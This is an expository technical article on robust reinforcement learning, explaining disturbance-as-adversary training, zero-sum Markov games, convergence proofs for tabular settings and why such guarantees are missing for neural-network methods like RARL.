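# Theoretical guarantees for robust reinforcement learning against disturbances, and why they are missing for neural networks

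## Disturbances as an opponent, and what a guarantee would promise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make better decisions by trial and error, using only a numerical reward as feedback. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and aircraft, mostly in simulation, because training on real machines is slow and can damage them. No simulator matches its machine exactly, so a controller that balances a simulated pendulum may drop a real one with a stiffer bearing. One remedy is disturbance-based robust reinforcement learning, in which a second program pushes on the simulated system during training and the controller must learn its task despite the pushes.

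Some versions of this training provably end in the controller that copes best with the worst disturbances. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states, linear systems with quadratic cost and, under restrictive conditions, problems in which a linear formula replaces a table of values. They do not apply to the versions that people run on simulated robots, which train neural networks. Identifying where the proofs stop applying requires exact definitions of "controller", "worst" and "end in".

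### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a motor-driven pendulum, the state is the angle and speed, and the action is the motor's torque.

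A policy π is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution over actions. Its return is the expected sum of rewards

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The value of a state is the return that a policy collects when it starts there.

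In a small problem, a computer can store one value per state in a table. Moos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Review of Foundations and Recent Advances* that this table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The two-legged walker that researchers often use to test these methods has 17 state variables, so dividing each into ten steps would give 10¹⁷ entries. Practitioners therefore replace the table with a function approximator, a formula with adjustable parameters θ. A neural network is such a formula, built from layers of weighted sums with a fixed non-linear function between them. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which still have about 5,700 parameters for the walker.

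Policy gradient methods train such a policy directly. They use sampled runs to estimate how the return changes with each parameter, then move all parameters a small step in the direction that raises the return. Repeating these steps leads toward a local maximum, which may not be the global one, an issue discussed below.

### Why a change in friction is a force

Control engineers have long treated errors in a model as forces that act on a correct one. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000), brought the idea into reinforcement learning, and their test pendulum shows how it works. With a weight of 1 kg on a rod of 1 m and a friction coefficient of 0.01, its motion follows

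φ̈ = 9.8 sin φ − 0.01 φ̇ + u + w,

where φ is the angle from upright, φ̇ the speed, φ̈ the acceleration, u the motor torque and w a disturbance torque. Suppose that the real bearing has friction 0.3. The real pendulum then moves exactly as the model does under the disturbance w = −0.29 φ̇. Suppose instead that the weight is 3 kg. Dividing through by the new mass gives w = −⅔(u − 0.01 φ̇): the heavy pendulum behaves like the light one with an opponent who cancels two-thirds of the motor's effort. Neither translation involves any approximation.

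Both disturbances depend on the motion of the system, so they don't behave like random noise. Morimoto and Doya reject the usual assumption of Gaussian disturbances for this reason. They argue that a model error produces correlated disturbances, which may push the system in the most harmful direction every time, so they plan for the worst disturbance.

An opponent can imitate a change in the machine only if it can push hard enough where the change acts, and this limit matters for any guarantee. Pinto and colleagues let their opponent apply a two-dimensional force to each of the walker's feet. These four force components cannot in general reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. They call it a hypothesis that a policy trained against the allowed forces will also withstand new masses and frictions. More recent evidence is mixed. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained controllers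 against forces only and then changed the masses. Their method had the lowest cost of the methods compared in 8 of 9 mass settings on a double pendulum, but its advantage was less pronounced on the easier single pendulum.

### Where the opponent acts

An external force is one of several things an opponent might control. Moos and colleagues sort robust reinforcement learning into four designs according to which part of the decision process the opponent alters. In transition-robust designs, the opponent chooses the transition probabilities P from an uncertainty set, which is a stated collection of candidates. In disturbance-robust designs, it applies forces. In action-robust designs, it corrupts the protagonist's output, for instance by mixing its own action into the protagonist's. In observation-robust designs, it falsifies what the protagonist perceives but does not alter the true state.

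Other work divides the field differently. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, distinguishes only between attacks on the dynamics and attacks on the observations. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test problems, has "disruptors" for observations, actions and the environment. A shove on a robot's foot would belong to the environment category.

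These categories overlap, and a proof for one sometimes applies to another. The heavy pendulum above is as much a corrupted action as an external force. An opponent that applies forces also implicitly defines an uncertainty set, which contains, for each state and action, the transition probabilities that the allowed forces can produce. Results on uncertain transitions can then apply to forces as well, provided that the set has the shape the proof requires. In practice, the designer of a disturbance-robust method has to specify only where the forces act and how strong they may be, whereas a transition-robust method requires specifying which transition probabilities are possible.

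### The game and its equilibrium

With the opponent added, the decision process becomes a zero-sum Markov game. At each step both players see the state s. The protagonist, the policy that someone wants to use afterwards, picks an action a by its rule π. The adversary picks a disturbance w by its rule ν. The next state follows P(s′ | s, a, w), the protagonist receives the reward r, and the adversary receives −r. If J(π, ν) denotes the protagonist's return, the robust training problem is

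max over π of ( min over ν of J(π, ν) ).

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of π, its return against the most damaging adversary allowed. The outer maximum gives the policy with the highest worst-case return.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (π°, ν°) from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone:

J(π, ν°) ≤ J(π°, ν°) ≤ J(π°, ν) for all π and ν.

The right-hand inequality is the useful one for an engineer because it means that π° collects at least J(π°, ν°) whatever the adversary does. A pair's exploitability measures how far it is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium.

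An equilibrium need not exist if the players may only use deterministic rules. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows the same hand loses every round to an opponent who knows it, so the max-min is −1 and the min-max is +1. If both players may randomize, both values are 0. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) cite a 1970 theorem by Maitra and Parthasarathy showing that, under suitable conditions, the two values are also equal in Markov games with randomized policies. They also construct a game with added action noise in which the best deterministic policy does strictly worse than the best randomized one.

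Pinto and colleagues also rely on the equality of max-min and min-max, which they take from earlier work. That result covers all randomized policies, but a network of fixed size can express only some of them. Classical proofs of the equality depend on being able to choose randomly between two policies and have the result count as another allowed policy. A random choice between two networks of a fixed size usually can't be expressed as a single network of that size.

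### The gain criterion

H-infinity control, the branch of control theory from which Morimoto and Doya started, measures robustness differently. Let z be an output that should stay small, such as the deviation from upright, and let the system start at rest. A controller meets the gain bound g if

∫ ‖z‖² dt ≤ g² ∫ ‖w‖² dt for every disturbance w.

Output energy is then at most g² times disturbance energy. Moving both terms to one side turns the criterion into a game over the integral of ‖z‖² − g²‖w‖², which the controller minimizes and the disturbance maximizes. The controller meets the bound if it can hold the maximum at zero. If g is too small, no controller can do this, and the game has no solution.

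The small gain theorem connects this to errors in the model. If the controlled system has gain at most g from disturbance to output, and the modelling error turns output back into disturbance with a gain below 1/g, the whole loop is stable. In the friction example, the error turns speed into torque with gain 0.29. Near the upright position, a controller that keeps the gain from torque to speed below about 3.4 will therefore keep the system stable with the stiff bearing, even though it never trained on one.

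The gain criterion lets the adversary apply a disturbance w of any size, but penalizes it by g²‖w‖². The game of Pinto and colleagues has no such penalty and instead limits the force the adversary can apply. A policy can do well by one standard and badly by the other, so a theorem about penalized disturbances does not automatically cover bounded ones.

Training a controller on the H-infinity ratio does not give it the H-infinity guarantee. Lee and Lee train their neural controller on accumulated cost divided by accumulated squared disturbance, and they state that this provides no formal guarantee. Their ratio is computed only for the adversary present in training, whereas the H-infinity norm takes the largest ratio over all disturbances. Testing against one adversary therefore gives only a lower bound on the gain, and a guarantee requires an upper bound.

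### Two learning algorithms

Morimoto and Doya work in continuous time. They add g²‖w‖² to the ordinary reward, so an adversary trying to minimize the total is penalized for large disturbances w. The best achievable value then satisfies a variant of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, the partial differential equation of two-player games in continuous time. Their actor-disturber-critic architecture approximates the solution with three learners that run simultaneously. The actor outputs a control and the disturber a disturbance, each with a little random noise added. The critic estimates the value of the current state, compares the estimate with what happens next, and corrects it. If the outcome was better than estimated, the actor shifts towards the noisy control it just tried, and the disturber shifts away from its noisy disturbance. If the outcome was worse, both shifts reverse.

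Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL, is the method of Pinto and colleagues and the one that most later work starts from. It uses two neural networks and lets them take turns:

1. Give both policies random parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of simulated episodes in which both policies act, keep the protagonist's states, actions and rewards, and improve the protagonist with a policy gradient method. Do this a set number of times.
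3. Freeze the protagonist. Run fresh episodes and improve the adversary in the same way, with the sign of the reward reversed.
4. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds, and return the last pair of policies.

Much of the method's appeal is that in steps 2 and 3, one player is fixed, so the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process that any standard optimizer can handle. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update may move the policy. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternation with a newer optimizer, proximal policy optimization.

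Step 2 improves the protagonist against the current adversary, whereas the robust objective is its return against the worst possible adversary. A change that raises the return against the current adversary can lower the return against the worst one, and the procedure would not detect this because it never computes the inner minimum. Pinto and colleagues write that the alternation continues until convergence, but their algorithm stops after a chosen number of rounds, and they do not prove that it converges. They also warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the protagonist from completing the task. Their evidence is experimental, and it shows that policies trained with an opponent coped better with altered masses and frictions than policies trained without one.

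### How the claim of missing guarantees arose

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues wrote that theory had dealt with uncertain transition probabilities in tabular settings and under linear function approximation, but that it was unclear whether the results could extend to neural networks. They said that deep-learning methods that had addressed the problem empirically, such as Pinto's, "are not backed by theoretical guarantees". This motivated their own action-robust design, which they prove converges when there are finitely many states. Their experiments use neural networks on continuous robot simulations, which the theorem does not cover.

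A year later, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) made the complaint more specific in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Nobody had settled whether RARL converges, what it converges to, how robust the result is, or whether the system stays robust during learning. They also criticized Morimoto and Doya's earlier algorithms, which they said came "without theoretical guarantees for either convergence or stability".

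The review by Moos and colleagues brought the claim to a wider readership. It notes that RARL lacks theoretical guarantees, citing Tessler and colleagues, and later describes the advances in "non-linear" disturbance-based learning as "partly without any theoretical guarantees". Later readers encounter this wording, which does not specify which advances lack guarantees. Papers from 2026 still make much the same claim. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lists among the known difficulties instability in simple linear settings and a training objective that has neither a single valley for one player nor a single peak for the other.

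The review overstates the older work when it says that Morimoto and Doya proved their approach coincides with the H-infinity solution in the linear case. They give a derivation and a simulation. The derivation concerns the problem formulation and shows that if the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic, the best value has the form −xᵀPx. Here x is the state, and the matrix P solves an algebraic Riccati-type equation familiar from control engineering, with one extra term for discounting. The controller given by P solves the problem as posed.

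Proving that the three learners converge to that P would require showing that the cost stays finite during learning, that the critic's errors vanish even as the actor and disturber change what it must estimate, and that the actor and disturber do not cycle endlessly in response to each other. Morimoto and Doya instead ran the algorithm on one linearized pendulum with g = 2. When they computed the policies from the critic, the matrix P, which has three free entries there, settled at the Riccati solution. In the full actor-disturber-critic, the policies "almost converged". They started from a controller that already stabilized the pendulum, "for stable learning". The run therefore shows that the algorithm can find the solution from a good start, but not whether it would do so from other starts or on other systems.

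### Five guarantees

"Theoretical guarantee" thus covers several statements, and a method may have some of them without the rest. Five are worth keeping apart:

- Existence: the game has a solution, an equilibrium or a controller that meets the gain bound.
- Convergence: the algorithm's policies, or their values, settle down.
- Optimality: the point where they settle is the solution, or lies within a stated distance of it.
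- Sample complexity: a stated number of simulated or real steps is enough to get that close.
- Stability during learning: every policy that the algorithm tries on the way keeps the system under control.

A game can have an equilibrium that alternating training never reaches. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to show each hand at random a third of the time. Suppose two players take turns as in RARL, each moving all the way to a best response. Against rock the protagonist learns paper, the adversary answers with scissors, the protagonist switches to rock, the adversary switches to paper, and the cycle repeats forever. The result can be worse in continuous control, where Zhang and colleagues found linear systems that have an equilibrium but become unstable under RARL's alternation.

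An algorithm can easily converge without reaching an optimal solution. Halving the step size after every update forces the parameters to converge, because the total distance they can travel is finite, but they may stop far from a solution. A more serious case is a gradient method that stops at a stationary point, where no small change helps either player to first order. This is not a problem in the linear-quadratic game because, as Zhang and colleagues note, every stationary point there is a Nash equilibrium. Neural networks in general have stationary points that are not Nash equilibria, so a proof that two networks reach a stationary point does not establish whether they are robust.

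An algorithm can also converge to the optimum without a usable bound on how many samples it needs. The classical result for single-agent learning, as Moos and colleagues restate it, requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, and it doesn't establish how good the policy is after a million steps. Zhang and colleagues prove a rate of convergence for a modified algorithm, but they measure it in updates and assume each gradient is known exactly, so the rate doesn't include the data needed to estimate those gradients.

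Stability during learning is independent of the other guarantees. A learner that never changes its safe initial controller stays stable but learns nothing, and an algorithm might reach the ideal controller only after trying several that let the robot fall. A fall does little harm in a simulator, where the next episode simply begins, but it can destroy a physical robot. Instability also undermines the linear-quadratic theory, because an unstable system can have infinite cost. As Zhang and colleagues stress, the quantity to be minimized is then no longer well defined and learning cannot proceed.

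All five guarantees concern a problem or an algorithm. A certificate, by contrast, is a checkable proof that one given policy meets a stated bound, regardless of how the policy was found. A policy from an algorithm with no guarantees may still have a certificate.

### Two meanings of "non-linear"

The word "non-linear" has two senses in the work above. Tessler and colleagues apply it to the function approximator, such as a neural network, when they doubt that the theory extends to the non-linear case. Zhang and colleagues apply it to the dynamics, or how the state responds to forces, when they list non-linear systems as future work. The review's phrase about "non-linear" robust learning probably has the first sense, since it follows a sentence on approximators, but a control engineer would naturally read it in the second.

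The two kinds of non-linearity vary independently. A game with a finite table of states can have arbitrarily non-linear dynamics, and the convergence proofs for finite games still hold because the table has a separate entry for every state. Conversely, one can train a neural network to control a linear system. The equilibrium is then still a linear controller that standard methods can compute, but the theorem that every stationary point is an equilibrium no longer applies, because it concerns the entries of a matrix rather than the weights of a network. RARL on a walking robot involves both kinds of non-linearity.

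There are also cases in between. For the full swing-up of the pendulum, which is non-linear, Morimoto and Doya represented the value by a network of bell-shaped functions. If only the heights of these functions change, the network is non-linear in the state but linear in its parameters. Proofs about approximation use linearity in the parameters.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the disturbance w can be any non-linear function of the state, so their otherwise linear model may approximate a non-linear machine, with w representing the difference. A guarantee for linear systems can then apply to real ones, as long as the approximation error stays within what the controller tolerates.

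## Finite states and actions: where convergence is proved

When a game has finitely many states, a computer can store a value for each state and update the values repeatedly until they stop changing. One short argument about this update proves existence, convergence and optimality. The argument holds for any dynamics, but it restricts how the adversary's choices at different states and times can depend on one another.

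### The contraction argument

Let v be a list of guesses, one number v(s) for each state. The minimax Bellman operator T replaces every guess by what the players can obtain from one more step, if the guesses are right about everything after it:

(Tv)(s) = max over π(s) of min over ν(s) of E[ r(s, a, w) + γ v(s′) ].

Here the players draw a and w from the probability distributions π(s) and ν(s). With finitely many actions on each side, the right-hand side is a small matrix game, which a linear program solves. The robust Bellman operator lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities themselves, from an uncertainty set 𝒫(s, a):

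(Rv)(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ], with s′ drawn from p.

The same proof shows that both operators are contractions. It starts with two lists v and u that differ by at most d at every state.

1. Fix the choices of both players. The rewards cancel, and the averages of v(s′) and u(s′) differ by at most d, so the two expectations differ by at most γd.
2. Let the adversary minimize. If two functions f and g differ by at most c everywhere, and y minimizes g, then min f ≤ f(y) ≤ g(y) + c = min g + c. Exchanging f and g gives the reverse bound, so the minima also differ by at most c.
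3. Let the protagonist maximize. The same reasoning applies to maxima.

Therefore Tv and Tu differ by at most γd at every state. Value iteration applies T repeatedly. From any starting list, it converges to the only list v° with Tv° = v°, and after k sweeps the largest error is at most γᵏ times the initial one. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that v° is the value of the game and that both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, extended the method to uncertain transition probabilities in 2005. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states as a theorem that a robust decision process with a suitable uncertainty set is a zero-sum game against an opponent who picks the transition probabilities.

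One of his examples is small enough to solve by hand. The game alternates between two states whatever the players do, and γ = 0.9. In state 0 they play matching pennies, which has value 0. In state 1 the protagonist's payoffs are 0 and 3 in the top row and 2 and −1 in the bottom row. The most the protagonist can guarantee there is an average of 1, by playing each row half the time. The values satisfy v(0) = 0.9 v(1) and v(1) = 1 + 0.9 v(0), so v(0) ≈ 4.74 and v(1) ≈ 5.26. Value iteration from zero needs 60 sweeps to come within 0.01 of both.

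The same game shows why a return measured in training is a poor guide to robustness. Garrido-Merchán evaluates a protagonist that plays its first action 80 per cent of the time against an adversary that plays its first action 25 per cent of the time. The protagonist collects 6.71 from state 0, well above the value of the game, but the same policy collects about −1.26 against its worst adversary.

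A computer stops after finitely many sweeps, so the guarantee must also cover an inexact v. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2025) gives a bound in terms of the residual, which is the largest change that one more application of T would make to v. If both players adopt the equilibrium of the one-step games at v, neither can gain more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the residual by deviating. That factor is 18 for γ = 0.9 and 198 for γ = 0.99, so long horizons require a much smaller residual for the same guarantee.

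The proof relies on the table at one step, where it assumes that the computer can store Tv exactly, with a separate entry for each state. A function approximator generally can't represent Tv exactly, so applying T and then fitting the approximator may no longer be a contraction.

### Separate choices at separate states

The operators take a minimum separately at each state. This is valid only if the adversary's choice at one state does not affect its options at other states, an assumption called rectangularity. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary can choose separately at each state, and (s, a)-rectangular if it can choose separately for each state-action pair.

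A force with a fixed limit, such as 5 newtons at every step, satisfies this condition because pushing now doesn't limit how hard the adversary can push later. An unknown but constant mass does not, because the pendulum can't be heavy in one position and light in another. Neither does a steady wind of unknown direction. Suppose a vehicle passes two places, and a wind from the left reduces its return by 10 at one while a wind from the right reduces it by 10 at the other. A steady wind can reduce the return by 10 in total, but a rectangular adversary can change the wind's direction between the two places and reduce it by 20, ignoring discounting.

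Engineers can still use a rectangular set that contains every constant wind or mass. The guarantee remains valid because adding possibilities can only lower the worst case. However, the guarantee may be very pessimistic, and the best policy for the larger set may not be the best for the real one.

Computing with the exact set is hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that for general uncertainty sets, even computing the worst-case return of one given policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. With s-rectangular sets of the usual convex shapes, the work at each state is a convex optimization problem, and for some shapes a linear program. The hardness comes from the dependence between states, which prevents working out the worst case one state at a time.

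A disturbance budget shared over time creates such a dependence. Suppose the adversary may give three hard shoves per episode. The worst outcome from state s then depends on how many shoves it has left. Adding that count to the state fixes this but makes the table four times as large. The protagonist must then know the count too, and a robot on a factory floor can't know it. An energy budget, which limits the sum of ‖w‖² over the episode, also makes the new state variable continuous, so a finite table can only approximate it. Tessler and colleagues credit Mannor, Mebel and Xu with a 2012 extension of robust decision processes to coupled uncertainty, also for tables.

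A penalty per step avoids the problem. If each disturbance w adds g²‖w‖² to the return that the adversary minimizes, as in the H-infinity game, the penalty joins the reward inside the expectation and the contraction proof still holds unchanged. Solving the penalized problem also solves some budget problems. For a fixed protagonist, let w° be a disturbance rule that minimizes the return plus the penalty, and let B be its expected discounted energy. No rule with expected discounted energy of at most B can lower the return further, because its return plus penalty would then be lower than that of w°. Each g therefore gives the exact worst case for one budget, though some budgets may not correspond to any g.

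### What the adversary sees before it acts

In T the players choose simultaneously, while in R the adversary picks p after seeing the action a. The protagonist therefore has no reason to randomize in R, because the adversary sees which action was drawn before it responds. Randomizing may help if the adversary must choose before seeing the action.

Garrido-Merchán observes that in a learned version of the game, this depends on whether the adversary's network receives the protagonist's action as an input. But his numerical example does not show the difference. The protagonist chooses between an action whose probability of success the adversary sets between 0.6 and 0.9, and another whose probability of success is fixed at 0.7. The adversary sets 0.6 whether it moves before or after the protagonist, so the protagonist should choose the safer action in both cases.

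The order of moves matters when harming one action leaves the adversary less power over another. Suppose two actions each succeed with probability 0.9, success is worth 10, and the adversary can lower the two probabilities by a total of 0.4. An adversary that sees the action before moving lowers that action's probability by the full 0.4, which leaves the protagonist an expected 5. An adversary that commits first can do the same if it can predict the action. But if the protagonist chooses by a fair coin flip, the adversary can only lower the average success probability to 0.7, however it divides the 0.4, so the protagonist expects 7. The s-rectangular sets that Badger and colleagues study have this form, because they limit the adversary's total change in each state and let it divide that change among all the actions.

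Forces produce the same effect without any allowance. Consider a game with a single state in which both players choose numbers b and b′ between −1 and 1. The system executes their average (b + b′)/2, and the reward is its absolute value. A deterministic protagonist always gets 0, because the adversary answers b with b′ = −b. Now let the protagonist choose +1 or −1 by a fair coin. Its expected reward is

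½ · (1 + b′)/2 + ½ · (1 − b′)/2 = ½,

whatever b′ is. It can't do better, since an adversary that always plays 0 holds every policy to at most ½. Over an infinite run with γ = 0.9, the best randomized policy is worth 5 and the best deterministic one 0.

In an example from Tessler and colleagues, the reward is the square of the executed action, and α is the adversary's share of that action. How much the protagonist loses by playing deterministically depends on α. At α = ½, a deterministic protagonist gets 0 and a randomizing one gets ¼. At α = 0.1, which they used in most of their experiments, the deterministic protagonist gets 0.64 and the randomizing one gets 0.81.

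The right order of moves depends on the physical error that the adversary represents. An adversary that sees only the state can imitate extra friction, because friction depends on speed. Extra mass cancels a fraction of the motor's actual torque, so an adversary imitating it must also see the outcome of a randomizing controller's coin toss. In the averaging game, such an adversary reduces the fair coin's ½ to 0. A guarantee for simultaneous moves therefore doesn't protect a randomizing controller against a wrong mass. For a deterministic controller the order doesn't matter, because an adversary that knows the controller's rule and the state can work out the torque.

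### Two models of corrupted actions

The two action-robust models by Tessler and colleagues are the closest proved methods to disturbance-based training. Both assume finitely many states but allow a continuous range of actions, provided that the range is compact (closed and bounded, such as torques from −1 to 1) and that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action.

In the probabilistic model, the system executes the protagonist's action b with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action b′ with probability α. "Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control" compares this to an occasional sudden push. In the noisy model, the system executes the blend (1 − α)b + αb′ at every step, which the paper compares to a constant interfering force or a change of mass. The heavy pendulum of the previous section fits the noisy model almost exactly.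 At α = ⅓, an adversary that plays b′ = −b reduces every torque b to b/3, which has the same effect as tripling the mass, apart from a small friction term.

The two models need different policies. In the probabilistic model only one player's action takes effect at a time, so the Bellman operator splits into two separate problems:

(Tv)(s) = (1 − α) max over b of q(s, b) + α min over b′ of q(s, b′),

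where q(s, b) = r(s, b) + γ E[v(s′)] is the value of executing action b. The protagonist's best choice does not depend on what the adversary would do in the same state, so an optimal deterministic policy exists. It plans for the adversary only through v, the value of the states to come. If states from which one bad action would be disastrous have low values, the protagonist avoids them. Tessler and colleagues also show that the model is a special case of a rectangular robust decision process, with an uncertainty set that α defines implicitly. A designer therefore has to specify one number instead of a set of probabilities.

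In the noisy model, the reward does not split into a separate term for each action, because it depends on the blend of the two. Optimal policies may have to randomize, as in the averaging game, which is an instance of this model with α = ½.

### Soft policy iteration and its rate

Value iteration moves the values by one step of foresight per sweep. Policy iteration works with complete policies. The version that Tessler and colleagues analyse repeats two operations:

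1. Hold the adversary fixed at νₖ and compute the protagonist's best response πₖ. This is an ordinary Markov decision process. Let vₖ be the resulting values.
2. Find the adversary's best one-step choice ν′, given vₖ, and move part of the way towards it: νₖ₊₁ = (1 − η)νₖ + ην′, with η between 0 and 1.

Their proof first shows that the values can only fall, and never below the solution: v° ≤ vₖ₊₁ ≤ vₖ. The lower bound holds because the protagonist always plays a best response, and against any adversary a best response collects at least the value of the game. They then split the new adversary into its two parts, which gives

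vₖ₊₁ − v° ≤ (1 − η)(vₖ − v°) + η(Tvₖ − Tv°).

The old part of the adversary leaves the error unchanged, and the new part multiplies it by γ. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − η + γη.

With γ = 0.9 and a full step (η = 1), the factor is 0.9, and 44 rounds cut the error a hundredfold. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99, and the same improvement takes 459 rounds. Each round requires solving a whole decision process. Tessler and colleagues expect the small step to be less sensitive to errors, by analogy with a single-agent method, but leave the error analysis to future work.

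For the probabilistic model, they also prove that the adversary's one-step choice is the policy that points furthest along the direction of steepest descent. The second operation then needs only a gradient, so it closely resembles what deep reinforcement learning already does. In the noisy model, the second operation is a small minimax problem that one gradient does not solve.

The theorem bounds the error of the values but does not by itself establish that the protagonist πₖ is robust. In the probabilistic model, πₖ is close to optimal once vₖ is close to v°, because the best response maximizes q. In the general game, πₖ may not be robust. Suppose the adversary in the averaging game has reached its optimal choice of 0. Always playing +1 is then a best response, and the pair earns exactly the value ½ per step, but a new adversary playing −1 would reduce that protagonist's reward to 0. To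 get a robust protagonist, one must either use the protagonist's solution to the one-step minimax problem at vₖ or exchange the roles, so that the adversary computes full best responses and the protagonist moves gradually. RARL also keeps the last protagonist it trained, and a good return against the adversary it trained against does not guarantee that this protagonist is robust.

The deep version, Action-Robust DDPG, departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways. It builds on deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard method for continuous control, and uses deterministic networks for both players. These networks can't represent the randomized policies that the noisy model may require, or the partial mixtures in the second operation. The method replaces those mixtures with a gradient step on the adversary's weights, and the full best response with a few gradient steps. In the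 main experiments, the protagonist took ten steps per adversary step in the probabilistic model and one in the noisy model. The simulated robots have continuous states, and a third network estimates the values, so Tessler and colleagues describe the method as a heuristic.

In the exact probabilistic model, the theorem lets the two players exchange roles without affecting convergence, but in one of their experiments with the deep version, giving the adversary more steps than the protagonist made performance worse. They suggest that the protagonist may have received too few updates, or that a better-trained adversary may have led the pair to a poor solution sooner.

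### Why updating both players at once can fail

Computing a full best response in every round is slow. In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method with faster rounds. Each round evaluates the current pair of policies against each other, which requires solving only a system of linear equations, and then moves both players to the equilibrium of the one-step games defined by the resulting values. The corresponding algorithm for a single agent always converges, but van der Wal showed in 1978 that the two-player version may not.

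*Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022) contains a one-state example in which each player has two choices. If v is the current guess, its numbers correspond to these one-step values for the protagonist, who maximizes:

| | Adversary plays A | Adversary plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist plays 1 | −3 + 0.75v | −2 + 0.75v |
| Protagonist plays 2 | −6 + 0.25v | −1 + 0.75v |

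The players start with the pair (1, A), whose value solves v = −3 + 0.75v, so v = −12. With this v in the table, the entries are −12 and −11 in row 1 and −9 and −10 in row 2. Row 2 is better for the protagonist in both columns, and against row 2 the adversary prefers B. The new pair (2, B) has value −4, which changes the entries to −6 and −5 in row 1 and −7 and −4 in row 2. Now A is better for the adversary in both rows, and against A the protagonist prefers row 1. This returns the players to (1, A), so the values alternate between −12 and −4 forever. The scheme never reaches the solution, which is the pair (2, A) with value −8.

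Value iteration from −12 gives −10, −8.5, −8.125 and −8.03, approaching −8. The slower kind of policy iteration reaches −8 exactly. If the adversary starts with A, the protagonist's best response is row 2, and the pair is already the solution. If the adversary starts with B, the protagonist's best response gives −4, the adversary switches to A, and the protagonist's new best response gives −8.

The slower scheme is usually named after Hoffman and Karp, who devised it in 1966 for a class of games with long-run average payoffs. *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (2012) traces the discounted version to Denardo in 1967 and to Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair in 1973. The soft policy iteration above generalizes it. It converges because every value it computes is an upper bound on v°, and the bounds only decrease. The joint evaluation of Pollatschek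 and Avi-Itzhak gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, since −12 lies below the solution and −4 lies above it.

Condon found that the algorithm can also cycle when both players switch to full best responses at once. In *Symmetric Strategy Improvement*, Schewe, Trivedi and Varghese (2015) explain that a change that improves one player's outcome worsens the other's, so the new pair of strategies is not guaranteed to be better than the old one for either player. Their algorithm, for turn-based games, changes a player's choice only where the change improves on the player's current strategy and agrees with its best response to the opponent.

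The scheme that evaluates both players' policies jointly took decades to fix. In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski published a repair that shortens each step until the squared residual falls far enough. Badger and colleagues found a counterexample with three states and γ = 0.6, in which only one player has a real choice. The squared residual has a kink at the starting point, so no step length passes the test and the search never ends. Their repair, residual conditioned policy iteration, accepts the joint evaluation only if it shrinks the residual by at least the factor γ, if necessary after a few corrective sweeps. Otherwise it takes an ordinary value iteration step, so it has the same contraction guarantee as value iteration.

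Another repair, proposed by Winnicki and Srikant (2023) in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, is to look further ahead by applying T several times before choosing the new policies. Each application shrinks the error by a factor of γ, so enough of them outweigh the error that joint evaluation can add. Winnicki and Srikant note that the Hoffman-Karp scheme may have to solve a number of decision processes proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so their method can save a lot of computation.

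The original low-compute scheme often works despite the counterexamples. In Badger and colleagues' tests on random games with 200 to 1,000 states, it and their repaired version both had a median time of 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration. On some robust inventory problems, however, the original scheme got stuck in a cycle. Convergence on one problem is therefore weak evidence of convergence on another, and the same is true for two networks that learn from each other by gradient steps.

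### How many samples a table needs

All these algorithms assume known transition probabilities, but a learner without them can still converge. Minimax-Q, which Littman introduced in 1994, stores a value for each combination of state, action and disturbance and updates the relevant one after every observed transition. Garrido-Merchán points out that its convergence was not proved until 1999, in an analysis by Szepesvári and Littman that relies on the contraction. The proof requires suitably decreasing step sizes and, like other results of its kind, infinitely many visits to every combination.

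Finite bounds exist for a learner that can start a simulator in any state with any pair of actions. Zhang, Kakade, Başar and Yang showed in 2020 that it can estimate the transition probabilities, solve the estimated game, and know the value to within ε after roughly

S · A · B / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, up to logarithmic factors. S, A and B are the numbers of states, protagonist actions and adversary actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 100 states, ten actions on each side, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a billion samples, and at γ = 0.99 a trillion. Winnicki and Srikant combine this analysis with their own planning algorithm.

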